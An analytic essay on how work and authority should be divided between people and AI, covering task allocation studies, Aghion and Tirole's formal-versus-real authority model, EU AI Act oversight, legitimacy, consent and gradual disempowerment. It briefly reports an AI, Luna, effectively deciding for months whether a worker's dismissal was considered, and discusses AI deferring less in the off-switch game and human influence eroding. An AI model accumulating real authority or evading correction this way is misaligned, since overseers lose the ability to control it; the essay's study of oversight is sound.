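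Others would give each part of the work to whoever does it better. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) assign roles by risk and complexity. The AI handles simple, low-risk tasks, perhaps with people assisting it. People lead on complex, high-risk tasks, and the AI challenges their decisions. Preferences can override efficiency, as when a parent wants to read a bedtime story that an AI could read just as well.

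An AI can split a difficult question into subtasks and pass people the ones it is least sure about. This uses people's strengths without having them repeat work the AI does better. When an AI did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people's accuracy on those questions rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of tasks. It did not rise on three tests of whether an AI was being deceptive, presumably because splitting a conversation by subject does not show whether the speaker is honest.

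The risk of a task does not by itself determine who should lead. If an AI makes fewer serious mistakes than a surgeon, the danger of an operation is a reason to rely on the AI more. Afroogh and colleagues argue, however, that people may catch rare but severe errors even when the AI is better on average. This is plausible but needs testing for each task. Being "better" can also involve more than accuracy. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) studies how people and language models assign projects when the AI is more accurate but a human worker would enjoy the task.

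A third group would leave the AI to act alone wherever people make its results worse. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this view when they concluded that it is usually best to give an X-ray to either a radiologist or the AI. The group's main argument is that when a doctor wrongly overrules a better AI, as doctors often did in the experiments, the patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The doctor's wish to stay involved is a poor reason to accept that. But an average can hide a small group of patients for whom the AI does badly, and once people leave the process, nobody may notice that its performance has changed.

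*Human Tool* argues for AI as the coordinator because people have limited attention and memory, and they lose track of details when a project has many connected parts. An AI can keep track of every constraint, which leaves people more time for the decisions that depend on their knowledge and wishes. The paper maintains that people remain "the ultimate locus of value".

*Human Tool* and Gao and colleagues agree that the work should serve human goals, but disagree about who decides when to involve a person. If the AI decides, the person never hears the questions it doesn't raise. It may not detect that it lacks something, or it may tend to continue without asking. In the maze study *Who Takes the Lead?*, no model left its first decision entirely to the person, even when the person had the shorter route.

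### Authority on paper and in practice

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a principal can lose control of decisions without losing the right to make them. Suppose a company director is choosing a supplier with help from an AI. Her favourite supplier would be worth 100 to her, and the AI's favourite would be worth 80, because its aims differ slightly from hers. With no supplier, she gets nothing.

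As before, *E* is the chance that she knows enough to choose, and *e* is the chance that the AI does. She approves the AI's proposal when only the AI knows enough, so the AI decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and her expected result is 100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)*e*.

Studying the suppliers takes time. If she does it, she gets 100, and if she doesn't, she gets 80*e* on average, so the benefit of studying them is 100 − 80*e*. As the AI gets better, that benefit shrinks. Suppose she responds by studying the suppliers less often:

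| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is informed (*e*) | 50% | 95% |
| Benefit to her of being informed | 60 | 24 |
| Chance that she is informed (*E*) | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that the AI effectively decides | 20% | 76% |
| Her expected result | 76 | 80.8 |

The director still signs every contract and could reject any of them, but the AI has most of the real authority. She is better off than before. She gave up her authority gradually, without anyone forcing her to, because at each point it made sense to review the contracts a little less closely.

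Her right to decide also becomes less useful. If she gave that right to the AI, it would choose its favourite supplier whenever both were informed, leaving her 20 worse off each time. Keeping the right is therefore worth 20*Ee*, or 6 with the weaker AI and 3.8 with the stronger one. If she stops studying suppliers altogether, *E* is 0 and the right is worth nothing.

That last result depends on the AI's proposals being better than nothing. If some could bankrupt the company, the director's right to refuse them would be very valuable, but only if she looked at suppliers closely enough to recognise the dangerous contracts before signing them.

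Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates take more initiative when they have more real authority, and have less reason to look for good projects when their boss often overrules them. This is a reason to give human employees some control. An AI does not obviously need this encouragement. If developers can train it to work just as hard when people overrule it, the principal can keep formal authority without reducing the AI's initiative.

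The model also helps explain what happened at the shop. Andon Labs always had the right to dismiss the worker, but for months Luna effectively decided whether anyone would consider it, until a reminder about the rules changed that. According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate has more real authority when superiors are overloaded, decisions are urgent, rules are lenient, or there are several superiors. All four conditions would apply to an AI that works quickly for a busy team with loose instructions.

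### Accountability, legitimacy and consent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

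This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 protects overseers' formal authority, and its requirement that they understand the system is meant to protect their real authority too. But a law can give someone the power to override an AI without giving her the time or skill to know when to use it. The article does not require a person to make every decision or to be better than the AI, nor does it require evidence that her corrections improve the results.

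The usual argument for such laws is that someone has to be accountable. A court can fine a company or jail an executive, but punishing an AI would achieve little. This is a strong reason to make a person or company answer for the outcome, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each decision. Andon Labs is responsible for its workers' wages even if Luna sets the opening hours. Blaming an employee for approving a decision she couldn't judge would protect the company more than the public.

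Legitimacy is a stronger reason for humans to lead in some roles. A jury can convict someone because the law gives a group of citizens that right, and an AI would not gain the right by being more accurate. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same act can be proper for one party in a relationship and improper for the other. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not normally the reverse.

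Earp and colleagues also describe relationships with AI as "layered", because the company that provides the AI shapes what it does. When an AI leads, its users are partly following that company. If the AI is planning a holiday, this hardly matters when the company wants the users to enjoy it, but it matters more if the company earns a commission on the hotel the AI chooses.

People can also consent to an AI's leadership, as a client may authorise a lawyer to act. A traveller who lets an AI plan her trip loses little if she can take back control at any time. But she can consent only for herself, and a hospital cannot consent for its patients. An employee who needs the job is also less free to refuse an AI manager than a traveller is to refuse an AI travel agent.

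Many people may not want to consent to an AI leading them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 287 people played with several AI partners and preferred those that deferred to them and left them a meaningful part of the work. The experiment took only 25 minutes and little depended on the result, so people might choose differently if an AI's leadership meant a better diagnosis.

Anyone who wants people to keep authority permanently cannot rely on the AI's uncertainty, because in the off-switch game the AI has less reason to defer as it learns what people want. Developers would have to base its deference on something else, such as legitimacy.

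### If nobody needs people's contribution

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond individual workplaces. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

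This could happen without any AI seizing power. Each company replaces people because its competitors do, and each government follows to avoid falling behind. Losses in one area then spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. People might still vote, but their votes would have less influence. A whole society would be in the director's situation, except that people might not end up better off.

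The argument counts against assigning work by performance alone. Each decision to give a task to a better AI can be right, and the decisions can still add up to a loss of human influence that nobody intended. Experiments that measure accuracy, effort or satisfaction would not detect this loss.

One reply is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners no longer contribute labour, yet politicians compete for their votes. People could own shares in AI companies and live on the income. But pensioners vote in countries that still depend on workers, and shareholders need a government that protects their property. Countries that earn most of their money from oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, perhaps because its democracy was well established before it found oil. This suggests strong institutions can survive such a change if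 they are in place early enough.

AI could also help people defend their interests by explaining proposed laws or negotiating on their behalf. This would work only if ordinary people's AI systems were roughly as capable as those of companies and governments, and were loyal to their users.

People can gain influence by saying what they want only if the AI already aims to satisfy them. This limits another reply, that people will always have something to contribute because only they can say what they want. A traveller's AI, for example, asks about her budget because its developers designed it to serve her. A worker can put pressure on an employer by striking because the employer loses money without him, but an AI that did not aim to satisfy the traveller's preferences would lose nothing if she withheld them.

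The argument is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues cannot show how fast the process would go or whether societies would respond in time. It still gives people a reason to keep some roles even where AI performs better, particularly in government, the courts and the armed forces, but much less reason to keep tasks such as planning their own holidays.

### What would change each side's mind

The positions depend on different facts, so different evidence would count against each.

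| Position | What it depends on | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People lead whatever the AI's ability | People can keep real authority | Trained overseers with enough time still miss most planted faults |
| Each subtask goes to the better party | Someone can tell in advance who is better | The division stops working when the AI or the mix of cases changes |
| The AI acts alone where people make results worse | Measured results include rare, serious errors | People catch enough of these errors to outweigh the ones they cause |
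| The AI coordinates and people supply what it lacks | The AI knows what it lacks | Projects fail over questions the AI never asked |

One trial could test much of this by using the same AI and the same kinds of people in all four arrangements and also scoring the AI alone. It would need to run for months, include some rare and serious faults, and give the people a few facts that the AI didn't have. The *Human Tool* trial compared two arrangements for 15 minutes each. Hu and colleagues' experiments came closer by switching who instructed and who selected, but the task was drawing animals.

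Even a perfect experiment would not settle all of the disagreement about who should lead. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveys people about how far they want AI to lead in everyday life and at work, and whether automation would take away the fulfilment of doing something themselves. Someone who wants people to lead because today's AI makes mistakes should change their mind if it stops making them, but that improvement gives no reason to change to someone who thinks a jury of citizens should decide whether a person goes to prison.
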